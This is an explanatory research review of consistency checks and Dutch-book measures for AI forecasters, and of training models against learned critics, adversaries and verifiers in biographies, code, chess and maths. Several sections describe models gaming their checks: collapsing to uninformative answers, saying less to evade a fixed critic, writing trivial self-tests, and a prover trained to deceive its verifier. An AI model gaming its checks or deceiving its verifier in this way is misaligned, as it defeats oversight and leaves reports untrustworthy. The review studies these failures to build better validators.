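As of October 2026, nobody seems to have trained a forecaster against a learned check generator and then measured its accuracy on future events, but researchers have built parts of such a system. One program finds the most profitable bet against any set of forecasts. A small neural network has learned to pick out inconsistent pairs of a model's answers to bet against, while that model was trained to remove the inconsistencies. In chess, an adversary generates its own test cases. Logic or the rules of the game determine which checks are valid in all of this work, so none of it relies on a language model to validate them.

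### The best bet on a fixed list of events

Each of the ten fixed checks tests one kind of relation. Andrews and Sarkar instead compute the best Dutch book against a whole group of forecasts, whatever relation the Dutch book exploits.

The events come from daily stock returns. The model sees a stock's last 60 returns, divided by their standard deviation, and forecasts where the next one will fall. Four ranges cover every possibility: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. Every combination of these ranges is an event, except the empty one and the one with all four, which leaves 2⁴ − 2 = 14 events. The model answers each question in a separate session.

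A bettor then stakes bᵢ on event i at the model's price pᵢ, where a negative stake is a bet against the event. The largest guaranteed profit t is the solution of a linear program:

maximize t, subject to

- Σᵢ bᵢ(ωᵢ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every possible outcome ω,
- Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here ωᵢ is 1 if event i happens in outcome ω and 0 if it doesn't. The second condition caps the total stake at one dollar.

One of their published examples comes down to three forecasts:

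- 0.4000 for a small fall (−1 to 0),
- 0.3833 for a small rise (0 to 1),
- 0.8167 for a small move in either direction (−1 to 1).

The first two forecasts should add up to the third, but they add up to only 0.7833. A bettor stakes a, b and c on the three events and wants the same profit whatever happens. If the stock makes a small fall instead of a large move, the first and third tickets pay out, which changes the profit by a + c, so a + c must be zero. Comparing a small rise with a large move gives b + c = 0. The bettor therefore stakes equal amounts on the fall and on the rise, and the same amount against the small move. If the stakes total one dollar, each is a third of a dollar.

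| Outcome | Bet on small fall | Bet on small rise | Bet against small move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fall | +0.200 | −0.128 | −0.061 | +0.011 |
| Small rise | −0.133 | +0.206 | −0.061 | +0.011 |
| Large move | −0.133 | −0.128 | +0.272 | +0.011 |

No other bet on these events can guarantee more. Raising the first two forecasts by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount makes all three coherent. If the shifted numbers were the true probabilities, a dollar staked on or against any of the three events would earn at most 1.1 cents on average. No mixture of such bets can have a higher average, so none can guarantee a higher profit.

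This conflict violates the But check, with the small fall as P and the small rise as ¬P∧Q. The program contains neither the But formula nor any other, but it found the three conflicting forecasts among the 14. It could equally have found a conflict that involved eight of them and matched none of the ten templates. It also detects small errors. Andrews and Sarkar chose this example as particularly incoherent, yet the arbitrage metric would give it only about 0.0009, less than a tenth of the score at which Paleka and colleagues count a failure.

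They tested 15 models on 100 combinations of stock and date from late 2025. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per dollar staked. For forecasts of a single event and its negation, the profit is half the difference between their sum and 1, so 0.002 is equivalent to two forecasts that add up to 1.004. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199, equivalent to a sum of 1.40. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between.

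The models differed much more clearly in coherence than in accuracy. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had significantly different profits, but only 32 had significantly different Brier scores. The training data for several of the models may have included the actual returns. A model that had memorized them would score perfectly on both measures, so such leaks could explain some of the correlation between coherence and accuracy.

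### Linked questions and stray remarks

GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the questions were more closely related. Adding 16 events that combined two stocks raised the bettor's largest guaranteed profit by 0.0024 on average. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the bettor can ignore the extra events, so adding them can never lower this profit.

Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size, each with four events about one stock and four about two stocks together. In the "linked" sets, the four joint events were all the ways one of the single-stock events could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. In the "dispersed" sets, the joint events belonged to different single-stock events, so no such sum applied. The linked sets allowed 0.001 more profit. When the joint events combined two days instead of two stocks, the difference was 0.002, about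 as large as the model's average profit on the basic questions.

Irrelevant remarks did more harm. The researchers added a short note from the person asking, such as a mention of having had coffee that morning. Most of the seven notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent, and the worst raised the profit about tenfold. In one of the two most harmful notes, the person admitted ignorance and then added "my gut says the probability is around 70%". A likely reason is that the model moves towards 70% on every question, including an event and its negation, which can't both have that probability.

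Randomness explains little of this, since the model gave the same answer on all five attempts in 95% of cases. When it saw all 14 questions in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared, so it could evidently make its answers consistent. But it didn't do so when each question came in a separate prompt, as questions from users do.

The same method works on distant events. The average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008 for forecasts of a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead.

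### Who chooses the events?

The linear program searches every bet on the events it receives, but the researchers choose those events. In their two-stock experiment, they gave the program all the single-stock events for both stocks, and it found no more than the larger of the two profits it had found for each stock separately. It found conflicts about how the two stocks move together only after the researchers added questions about both.

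A check generator would have to make that choice, and the linear program could then score it. In one sentence of *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews suggests that a second model could propose new problems based on the penalties from earlier ones, but he didn't test this. Stock returns would be a good place to start, because every event is a list of ranges and a computer can work out how any two events are related. A generator confined to such events could not write a false check, but its checks could not cover elections, wars or anything else people describe in words.

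### A bettor inside the training loop

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) goes further and trains models against a bettor. The paper has one author, and no outside expert has reviewed it, though language models acting as referees criticized earlier drafts. The experiments cover real facts, such as which of two mountains is higher, and facts about invented objects, but not future events.

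Dragonevskiy proposes to define understanding by resistance to Dutch books. A model understands a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if no bettor who combines at most k statements can guarantee a profit above ε per dollar staked. With k = 2, the bettor can compare a statement with its negation, or one statement in two formats. With k = 3, the bettor can also test conjunctions and transitivity (if A is older than B and B is older than C, then A is older than C). A computer can check all such bets in a reasonable time for any fixed k, but it can't check full coherence that way. Even readers who doubt that the definition captures understanding can use it as a graded measure of coherence.

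The paper also argues that ordinary language model training creates inconsistency. Suppose two writers produce equal amounts of text, and the first affirms a statement that the second denies. Formal prose comes from the first writer with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and casual prose with probability (1 − ρ)/2. A model that predicts text perfectly will give the statement one of those two probabilities, depending on the style of the question, even though the person asking may choose a style for reasons unrelated to whether the statement is true. A bettor can sell a ticket on the statement at the higher price and buy one at the lower price for a certain profit of ρ. More data doesn't help, because the model already predicts the text as well as possible.

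Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to stop the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for every model. In the first measurement, the medians for four small models were between 0 and 0.024. He accepted this negative result for the measure he had chosen, but then looked at each kind of bet separately and found larger profits on negations and on questions asked in two formats, Russian yes/no and English true/false. The training experiments target those two kinds. By his own account, he wrote new success criteria before each run, but there is no other record of when he wrote them.

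### First a scripted opponent, then a trained one

The first opponent was a formula whose profit is |F(x) + F(¬x) − 1|/2 on a negation pair and half the difference between the answers on a question asked in two formats. Adding this profit to the training loss amounts to consistency training on a fixed set of two checks. The loss, which also rewarded correct answers to factual questions, was used to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba.

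Dragonevskiy found that in two of the four runs, the model became coherent by giving answers that didn't track the truth. This collapse took two forms: the model either gave every statement a probability of 0.5, or gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts. Paleka and colleagues had discussed the first form, a constant forecaster, only as a hypothetical.

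The second experiment used ten runs and added a Brier term on the statements the bettor bet on, wherever their truth was known. The third replaced the bettor's formula with a small neural network. This learned bettor received eight pairs of statements at a time and divided a one-dollar budget among them. Four pairs were logically related, and the other four were decoys, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. The network's inputs were the model's probabilities and surface features, such as negation words and shared vocabulary, with no label showing which pairs were genuine.

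The table gives averages over runs. The first three columns of figures are guaranteed profits per dollar staked, where lower is better. "Chains" are questions that require combining several comparisons.

| Training | Negation | Two formats | Transitivity, not trained on | Accuracy, facts | Accuracy, chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 0.004 | 55% | 73% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 0.020 | 83% | 94% |
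| Facts and formula | 0.003 | 0.043 | 0.006 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts, formula and Brier term | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.002 | 85% | 91% |
| Learned bettor in place of the formula | 0.000 | 0.041 | not given | 84% | 74% |

With the Brier term, the model became far more coherent and stayed about as accurate as the one trained on facts alone. Without the bettor, the Brier term reduced the negation profit to 0.118 and did not improve agreement between formats, so the bettor accounts for the improvement in agreement and most of the reduction in negation profit.

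The held-out results are encouraging but limited. Dragonevskiy's theory predicted that training on pairs would not improve relations among three statements, but transitivity improved in all ten runs. Conjunction, the other untrained relation, showed no clear change in the first experiment, and the results for the ten later runs do not include it.

The author also tested whether the model had learned to recognize only one phrasing of "not", by repeating the training on Phi-3.5, a Microsoft model, and then using a Russian phrase for negation that had never appeared in training. The median profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for the model trained only on facts. With the phrase used in training, the median profit was almost exactly zero. So the model had learned something about negation in general, plus a little that depended on the wording.

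By the end, the learned bettor put about 75% of its budget on genuine pairs, up from about half. It seems to be the closest anyone has come to the adversary that Paleka and colleagues proposed, but it differs in two important ways. The network chooses from a pool of two known kinds of pair, generated from templates, and never writes a question itself. It also can't profit from a false check. For a decoy, the software counts all four combinations of true and false as possible, so no bet on it guarantees a profit. In the earlier football example, the software would always count a draw as a possible result.

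Accuracy on chains was 74% with the learned bettor, compared with 91% with the formula, which is a warning sign. The 74% comes from four runs with widely varying results, and Dragonevskiy had not made accuracy on chains a success criterion. He attributes the drop to the instability of adversarial training.

Model size also caused problems. When the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen was trained against the formula, one run in four collapsed to 51% on facts. Four further runs, two at each of two other settings, avoided this, but two runs are too few to show how reliable a setting is. The untrained version was also almost certain of nearly everything it said. A model that always answers 0 or 1 passes many checks easily, so the low profits recorded for it partly reflected overconfidence.

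Dragonevskiy concedes most of the remaining objections. A "coherent flat-earther" would pass every logical bet, and the training reduces factual errors only through the correct answers in the loss. Training and test questions come from the same families of templates, and nobody has tried the method on free text. Reading the probabilities from a model's first word was also fragile. In one discarded run, a Cyrillic answer letter clashed with the first part of the Russian word for "true" and reversed the answers.

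### An adversary that writes its own tests

In chess, an adversary can create new test cases instead of choosing them from an existing pool. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) studied whether 24 small language models had learned the rules of chess from lists of moves alone. A model is "sound" if its next move is legal after every legal sequence of moves.

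Trying every legal sequence is impossible, so the adversary plays a game. It takes White, the model takes Black, and the adversary wins if the model makes an illegal move. The strongest version chooses each move as follows:

1. List White's legal moves.
2. For each of them, ask the model how likely it would be to give each possible reply.
3. Note the highest probability it gives to an illegal reply.
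4. Play the move for which that probability is largest.

Balogh and Jelasity compared this with four other ways of choosing White's moves, in 1,000 games per model. The table shows the share of games in which two of the models broke the rules. One model was trained on 10 million random games, and its test games started from openings in that training data. The other was trained on 16 million human games, and its test games started from random positions after each side had made 30 moves.

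| How White chooses its moves | Model trained on random games | Model trained on human games |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply most likely | 97% | 86% |
| At random | 67% | 50% |
| Makes the model's apparent picture of the board most wrong | 54% | 25% |
| Picks the move the model finds least likely | 52% | 37% |
| Picks the move the model finds most likely | 17% | 35% |

On ordinary test games, models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time, so average performance was almost no guide to the failures an adversary could find. The model trained on human games also looked much better from familiar openings, where the strongest adversary beat it only about 39% of the time. It had apparently learned to stay within the kinds of game it knew.

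Two of the adversaries did worse than random moves against both models. One tried to confuse a small add-on network that reads the position of the pieces from the model's internal activations, but that reading had little influence on the model's moves. A developer who tested only with these two adversaries would have badly underestimated how often the models fail. The same could happen with a check generator that targets the wrong weakness.

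The validator problem doesn't arise here, because a short program can list the legal moves in any position. The adversary searches only within that list, so every test it produces is valid however hard it optimizes. The same program checks whether the reply is an error. No such program exists for elections or lawsuits. Balogh and Jelasity used their adversary only to test the models, not to train them on the games they lost.

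### The closest work on real forecasts

Work that builds directly on Paleka and colleagues has used only fixed relations. Chandak and colleagues used the ten checks only to test a model they had trained on outcomes. *Revealed Rationality* also lists a 2025 proposal by Lee and co-authors to add consistency rewards to forecaster training, and a 2026 study in which Kim and co-authors fine-tuned models on a self-consistency loss. It does not mention an adversary when describing these projects.

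In mathematics, there is a question writer that adapts to a model's inconsistency. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) describes a framework called R-Zero, in which one model writes problems and another, the solver, answers each of them several times. The writer's reward is highest when half of the answers agree with the most common one, and it is reduced for problems that resemble others in the same batch. The solver then trains on the most common answer as if it were correct. The check compares the solver's answers to a single question, so the writer doesn't have to relate one question to another. The writer can still produce invalid problems, and the paper tests training the solver on repaired ones instead.

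Yuan and colleagues come closest to a generator and validator for real forecasting questions. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote their negations, sets of alternatives and chains, and a language model judge removed the faulty ones. The questions followed these three patterns regardless of the forecaster's weaknesses. For the test set, the judge rejected one of 1,581 negations, 25 of 1,587 chains and 35 of 404 sets of alternatives. It may have rejected sets of alternatives most often because each set has to cover every possible outcome.

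The researchers then checked 150 approved groups by hand, 50 of each kind, and found no mistakes. If a share p of the approved groups were wrong, the chance of drawing 50 good ones would be (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 5.8%. The audit is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 6% for any one kind. That would be good enough for many purposes, but Claude had no incentive to fool the judge. Yuan and colleagues suggest training a model to decide which events to relate and how. If that model's reward depended on the violations it found, it would have such an incentive, and its groups would need a new audit.

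## What happened in other tasks when a trained adversary chose the checks?

Researchers have used an adversary that adapts to the model, as Paleka and colleagues proposed for forecasters, on models that write biographies, computer programs and solutions to maths problems. In those tasks, researchers can check independently whether the adversary is right, for example by consulting an encyclopedia, comparing with a known answer or running a program. The results therefore show what a trained adversary achieves with a good validator, which forecasting questions about 2028 don't have yet.

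### A critic that names one likely error

The closest match to the proposal is RLAC, short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, start from tasks where a good answer must meet more requirements than anyone can check. Every claim in a biography should be true, and a program should handle every possible input. Let R(a, c) be 1 if answer a meets requirement c, and 0 if it doesn't. The answer is fully correct when

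min over c of R(a, c) = 1.

One unmet requirement makes the minimum zero, so a critic that can find it saves the cost of checking all the others. The generator, which writes the answers, tries to raise the expected value of R, and the critic tries to lower it by choosing c. For biographies, a round of training goes as follows:

1. The generator writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. For each biography, the critic makes four proposals. Each gives the number of a sentence and, in at most eight words, a claim in it that the critic expects to be false.
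3. The validator confirms that the claim really appears in that sentence, so that the critic can't earn a reward by inventing an error. It then compares the claim with Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is false, the critic gets 1 and the generator 0. If it is true, the rewards are reversed. Training moves both models towards the outputs that earned 1 and away from those that earned 0.

Wu and colleagues trained on 120 people and tested on 50 others. The generator and the critic both started as copies of the same Qwen3 model. The table gives results for eight-sentence biographies written by the 8-billion-parameter version. FactScore is the share of a biography's facts that are correct.

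| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore | Calls to the validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | none |
| Score from a fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | none |
| Check of every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Trained critic | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

On eight-sentence biographies, the critic did slightly better than a method that checked every fact, with 5.7 times fewer calls to the validator. These biographies contain about 30 facts each, and the critic submits only four claims. On four-sentence biographies, which contain about 17 facts, it made 4.4 times fewer calls. These figures leave out the computation needed to train and run the critic.

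Training against the reward model moved the biographies far from the original model's style without a matching gain in accuracy, much as Gao and colleagues would have predicted. With the critic, FactScore initially fell from 0.653 to 0.641 in the early rounds, when the critic often objected to trivial points or to true claims.

One reason for caution is that the same software was the validator in training and the judge in testing. If it wrongly accepts some kinds of false claim, the generator may have learned to make them, and the test wouldn't show it.

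The programming results don't have this weakness, because the test problems came from public benchmarks. The critic reads a problem and a program, then writes an input on which it predicts the program will fail. In one published example, a function had to resize a drawing. The untrained critic tried it on an empty canvas, where nothing could go wrong. The trained critic enlarged a canvas that was already filled in, and the function erased the drawing.

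The validator, rather than the critic, determines the correct output by running a reference program on the same input. The training data contained no reference programs, so Wu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model write them and kept those that passed the existing tests.

Training with the critic raised that same Qwen model's average benchmark score from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on the dataset's own fixed tests. The gains are small, but training with the critic used only 2,000 of about 22,000 problems. It also ran 97.5% fewer tests, mostly because it used fewer problems. Per problem, it ran about 96 tests instead of about 357.

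### Did the critic have to keep learning?

The most important comparison for Goodhart's law is between a critic that trains along with the generator and one that stays fixed. A fixed critic still chooses what to attack in each new answer, so it is more flexible than a fixed set of checks. But it can't adapt when the generator learns which mistakes the critic misses.

Wu and colleagues ran this comparison on eight-sentence biographies with the 4-billion-parameter model. They also tried replacing the validator's verdicts with random ones.

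| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

On FactScore alone, the fixed critic did at least as well as the trained one. The gap of 0.008 is too small to matter, since repeated runs of the trained version varied by about 0.016. But the generators reached their scores differently. Compared with the original model, the generator trained against the fixed critic wrote fewer facts of every kind, including correct ones, while the generator trained against the trained critic wrote more correct facts and far fewer wrong ones.

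Wu and colleagues conclude that the fixed critic only inflated precision, which is a little harsh, because a reader who mainly wants to avoid errors might prefer the fixed critic's biographies. About four of the roughly five extra facts in the trained critic's version were correct. Still, a model can easily avoid criticism by saying less, as a forecaster could by moving its answers towards 50%.

The difference is clearer in the critics' accuracy. By the end of training, only about 19% of the fixed critic's accusations were right (the validator rejected the rest), while the trained critic was still right about 40% of the time. A critic choosing claims at random might have done almost as well as the fixed critic, since about 18% of the facts in the test biographies were wrong. This comparison is rough because the 19% comes from the training biographies.

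The same thing happened in programming. The share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The fixed critic's tests had become small variations on its earlier ones.

The effect on the finished programs is much less certain. On HumanEval, a standard benchmark of 164 problems, the model solved 91.5% before training, 92.1% after training with the fixed critic and 93.3% after training with the trained critic. The difference between the two critics is two problems.

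There is fairly good evidence that a generator learns to get past a fixed critic, and that continuing to train the critic keeps it useful. The evidence that this training produces better answers is weaker.

The run with random verdicts ended below the untrained model, which confirms that the game depends on its validator. Random verdicts are an extreme case, though, and the reference programs in the coding task were nearly always right, since 99.7% of them passed the original tests. A language model that validates forecasting questions would probably be more reliable than random verdicts and less reliable than those programs, but Wu and colleagues didn't test a validator like that, such as one that was wrong 5% of the time.

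### Training the judge against a deceiver

RLAC trains the critic and the generator but not the validator. By contrast, an earlier OpenAI project trained the judge to withstand deception. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted a strong model to write maths solutions that a weaker model, and eventually a person, could check.

In the game, the verifier is a small model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct, and the prover is a much larger model that writes solutions in either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles, the prover earns a reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier's pretraining used about a thousandth as much compute as the prover's.

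In each round, Kirchner and colleagues first trained a fresh verifier on an even mix of correct and wrong solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds. They then trained the prover against that verifier by reinforcement learning. A trick that worked in one round became training data for the next verifier, so the sneaky prover had to find another.

The verifier did become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training separate attackers solely to deceive it. After the first round of training, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack for the full 8,000 training steps that the attacks lasted. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the fifth round. Verifiers with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and verifiers as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round.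 Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover of equal size can predict the verifier's mistakes.

They also ran a version called "iterative Goodharting", in which the prover was not assigned a role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then trained a new verifier on what it had written. The prover's accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, and for some verifier sizes it eventually stopped collapsing within 8,000 steps. This is direct evidence that retraining the verifier on a model's exploits can postpone Goodhart's law, although it worked less well for the smallest and largest verifiers.

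The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to check. In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training a prover only to get the right answer made its solutions long and eventually almost unreadable, and the contractors made nearly twice as many errors. After the game, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's.

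The game improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". In 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposed avoiding it by training one model purely to solve the problems and a second, the "translator", to rewrite the first model's solutions in a form that a weaker model can check.

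The sneaky prover is trained to write things that are wrong but look right to the validator, and a badly rewarded check generator might learn to do the same. A developer could train a validator of forecasting checks in the same way, with one model writing valid checks and another writing plausible false ones.

But the method needs labels. A program compared each solution's final answer with a known one, so Kirchner and colleagues could label as many new deceptions as they liked in every round. They note that without labels a verifier would have to rely on other signals, and they suggest consistency as one. That signal doesn't help a developer who needs the validator to make consistency checks trustworthy.

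### An earlier attempt with human adversaries

The idea of training against an adversary's best attacks predates both projects. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used people as the adversaries. They wanted to know whether such training could remove even very rare failures.

In their system, a language model wrote the next sentence of a story, and a classifier was supposed to reject any sentence that added an injury to a character. Contractors then looked for injuries that the classifier would accept. In a later round, they had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. GPT-3 also paraphrased successful attacks. Human labellers decided whether each example contained an injury, and the classifier was trained on almost 19,000 labelled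 examples from these attacks.

Before this training, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to find a failure with the tool and 20 minutes without it. Afterwards, they needed 26 minutes with it and 44 without. This improvement did not appear in an ordinary test on a random sample, where every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries.

Training made the classifier about twice as hard to break with the methods it had trained against, but people could still break it. Two details of how they broke it are relevant to a check generator.

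As the classifier improved, the contractors' successful attacks became more ambiguous. In an early one, a character claimed to be fine, but a friend pointed out that the character had only one hand left. Against the final version, the worst example in a small sample only implied that someone's father had died in the past. A check generator would probably drift in the same direction, towards questions whose logical relation is disputable, because only those would still produce violations. The shift in the contractors' attacks also made the classifier's remaining failures look milder than they were. When the researchers attacked the final classifier themselves, using other strategies, they found that it accepted injuries that were more blatant.

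More encouragingly, attacks that worked on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, while the final classifier resisted most of the old attacks. Its remaining weaknesses had therefore been there from the start. Training hadn't simply swapped one set of failures for another, as it might if the classifier and adversary were cycling through the same strategies.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to fine-tune a language model to do the contractors' job, but failed. RLAC's critic shows that a model can now serve as the adversary, at least where a validator can check its claims automatically.

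### When the test writer gets it wrong

Researchers have most often trained an adversary and its target together on programming tasks. A unit test consists of an input and the output that a correct program should give. If a model writes a test with the wrong expected output, a correct program fails it, just as a correct answer can fail a false consistency check.

Wrong tests are very common before training. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a single model to write both code and tests in a system called CURE. The table shows the share of tests that were correct for a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

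| Benchmark | Correct tests before training | Correct tests after training |
|---|---|---|
| CodeForces | 20.7% | 82.3% |
| LiveBench | 27.8% | 73.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7% | 81.4% |
| CodeContests | 43.8% | 86.0% |
| MBPP | 72.8% | 91.6% |

Even after training, between 8% and 27% of the generated tests were wrong. CURE limits the effect of these errors in two ways. During training, it bases the programs' reward only on existing tests known to be right. When it uses generated tests to choose among finished programs, it picks the program that passes the most, so a few wrong tests won't necessarily change the choice.

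The mathematics shows how much error such a vote can tolerate. Let p be the share of tests that are right. A correct program passes all the right tests and, by assumption, none of the wrong ones, so it passes a share p. A faulty program passes a right test with probability a and a wrong test with probability b. The correct program's expected lead is

μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b.

With enough tests, the vote almost always picks the correct program if μ is above zero. CURE's training reward is an estimate of μ. After training with it, a was 36.5% and b was 9.1%, so the vote would favour the correct program even if only 15% of the tests were right. With a simpler reward, given for any test that all the correct programs passed, the model wrote more permissive tests, and a and b rose to 42.2% and 14.7%.

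A vote among consistency checks would fail with far fewer false checks than a vote among unit tests, because b would be much larger. A wrong unit test usually requires one particular wrong output, and few faulty programs happen to produce it, but a false consistency check passes a whole range of wrong forecasts. For example, the false football check from earlier, which left out draws, passes any two forecasts that add up to 1, including 0.5 and 0.5, but fails the perfect ones.

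CURE's test writer also isn't a true adversary, since it earns nothing for failing a correct program. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) set two models against each other. One writes programs and is rewarded when they pass tests, and the other writes tests and is rewarded when programs fail them. They argue that if a single model did both jobs and could see the program it was testing, it would write trivial tests for itself to collect easy rewards. With separate models, the test writer can safely read the program and target its weak points.

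To deal with wrong tests, Code-A1 runs every proposed input through a correct reference program. If the expected output was wrong, the system replaces it with the right one and keeps the test. It discards inputs that cause an error in the reference program. A wrong expected output therefore never misleads the program writer, but it does cost the test writer part of its reward, which is

½ · (share of its tests that were valid) + ½ · (a score for difficulty).

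The model writes trivial tests if validity counts for too much, and invalid ones if it counts for too little. The system also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed, and reuses each one until the program writer passes it. This guards against cycling, since a program writer that repeats an old mistake loses reward. Wang, Yan and colleagues report that their program writers did better than models trained on human-written tests at all three sizes they tried.

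A third approach, used in *ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026), has the adversary write only test inputs, without expected outputs. A program fails if it crashes or doesn't finish in time. Confirming a crash doesn't require a reference solution, but the input might be invalid, so the system discards any test that all 16 candidate programs fail. Training with the remaining tests improved programming on all three benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, for example, the share of problems a 4-billion-parameter model solved on the first attempt rose from 32.4% to 37.5%.

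Programs can go wrong without crashing, and Huang and colleagues still used existing tests with known answers to help select the programs for training. Copying the rule of discarding tests that every program fails would remove the false football check, because a good forecaster would fail it every time, but it would also remove a valid check that exposed an error the forecaster always makes.

### What could validate a check on the future?

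In each of these tasks, the validator has access to something that neither player can alter.

| Task | What the adversary proposes | What settles the matter | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | A claim that may be false | Wikipedia | Errors in Wikipedia or in reading it |
| Programs, full tests | An input that may give a wrong output | A reference program | Mistakes that the reference shares |
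| Programs, crashes only | An input that may cause a crash | Running the program | Wrong outputs without a crash |
| Maths | A wrong solution that looks right | The known final answer | Bad reasoning with a right answer |
| Stories | An injury that the classifier misses | Human labellers | Borderline cases |

Most of these validators establish that the model's answer is wrong. When Wikipedia contradicts a claim, the generator learns which claim to drop. A validator for consistency checks only confirms that some questions are logically related in a particular way. RLAC's gains in accuracy came from a validator with access to the facts, so they can't be carried over to forecasting. But the finding that a trained adversary keeps discovering errors after a fixed one has stopped might carry over.

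The smaller job has the advantage that it can be done without waiting until 2028, because we already know, for example, whether a football match can end in a draw.

Reference text could settle many such points. A validator might look up the rules of the competition, the election law or the conditions under which a prize committee makes no award, and accept a check only if it can quote the passage that supports the claimed relation. RLAC first tests whether the disputed claim appears in the named sentence, and a similar test could guard against invented quotations. Reference text would work best for events with written rules, which wars and market crashes lack.

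A developer could also use human labels to train a validator against a sneaky check writer, as Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier. Redwood's project shows that a small organisation can collect thousands of labels for adversarial examples. But this would be expensive, because each round produces new tricks that people would have to label. Judging by the stories, the hardest cases would be the ones on which labellers disagree.

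Testing the check on past events would be the closest equivalent to running a program. Suppose the generator claims that "Team A wins" and "Team B wins" are opposites. The validator could check both against earlier matches, and a single draw would refute the claim. If a quarter of matches end in draws, the chance that 20 past matches include none is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

A historical record would often miss rare exceptions. If a committee withholds its prize in 2% of years, a 20-year record has a two-thirds chance of containing no such case. A check that ignores such an exception is false, but it usually does little damage. Correct forecasts for two finalists might be 0.50 and 0.48, which sum to 0.02 less than the check requires. The arbitrage metric scores that gap at only 0.0004, far below the failure threshold of 0.01. But if the correct forecasts are 0.979 and 0.001, the same gap scores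 about 0.013 and counts as a violation, so a generator searching for false checks that produce violations would favor extreme forecasts like these. A developer could ignore violations that an exception of one or two percent would explain, but would then overlook real inconsistencies about unlikely events.
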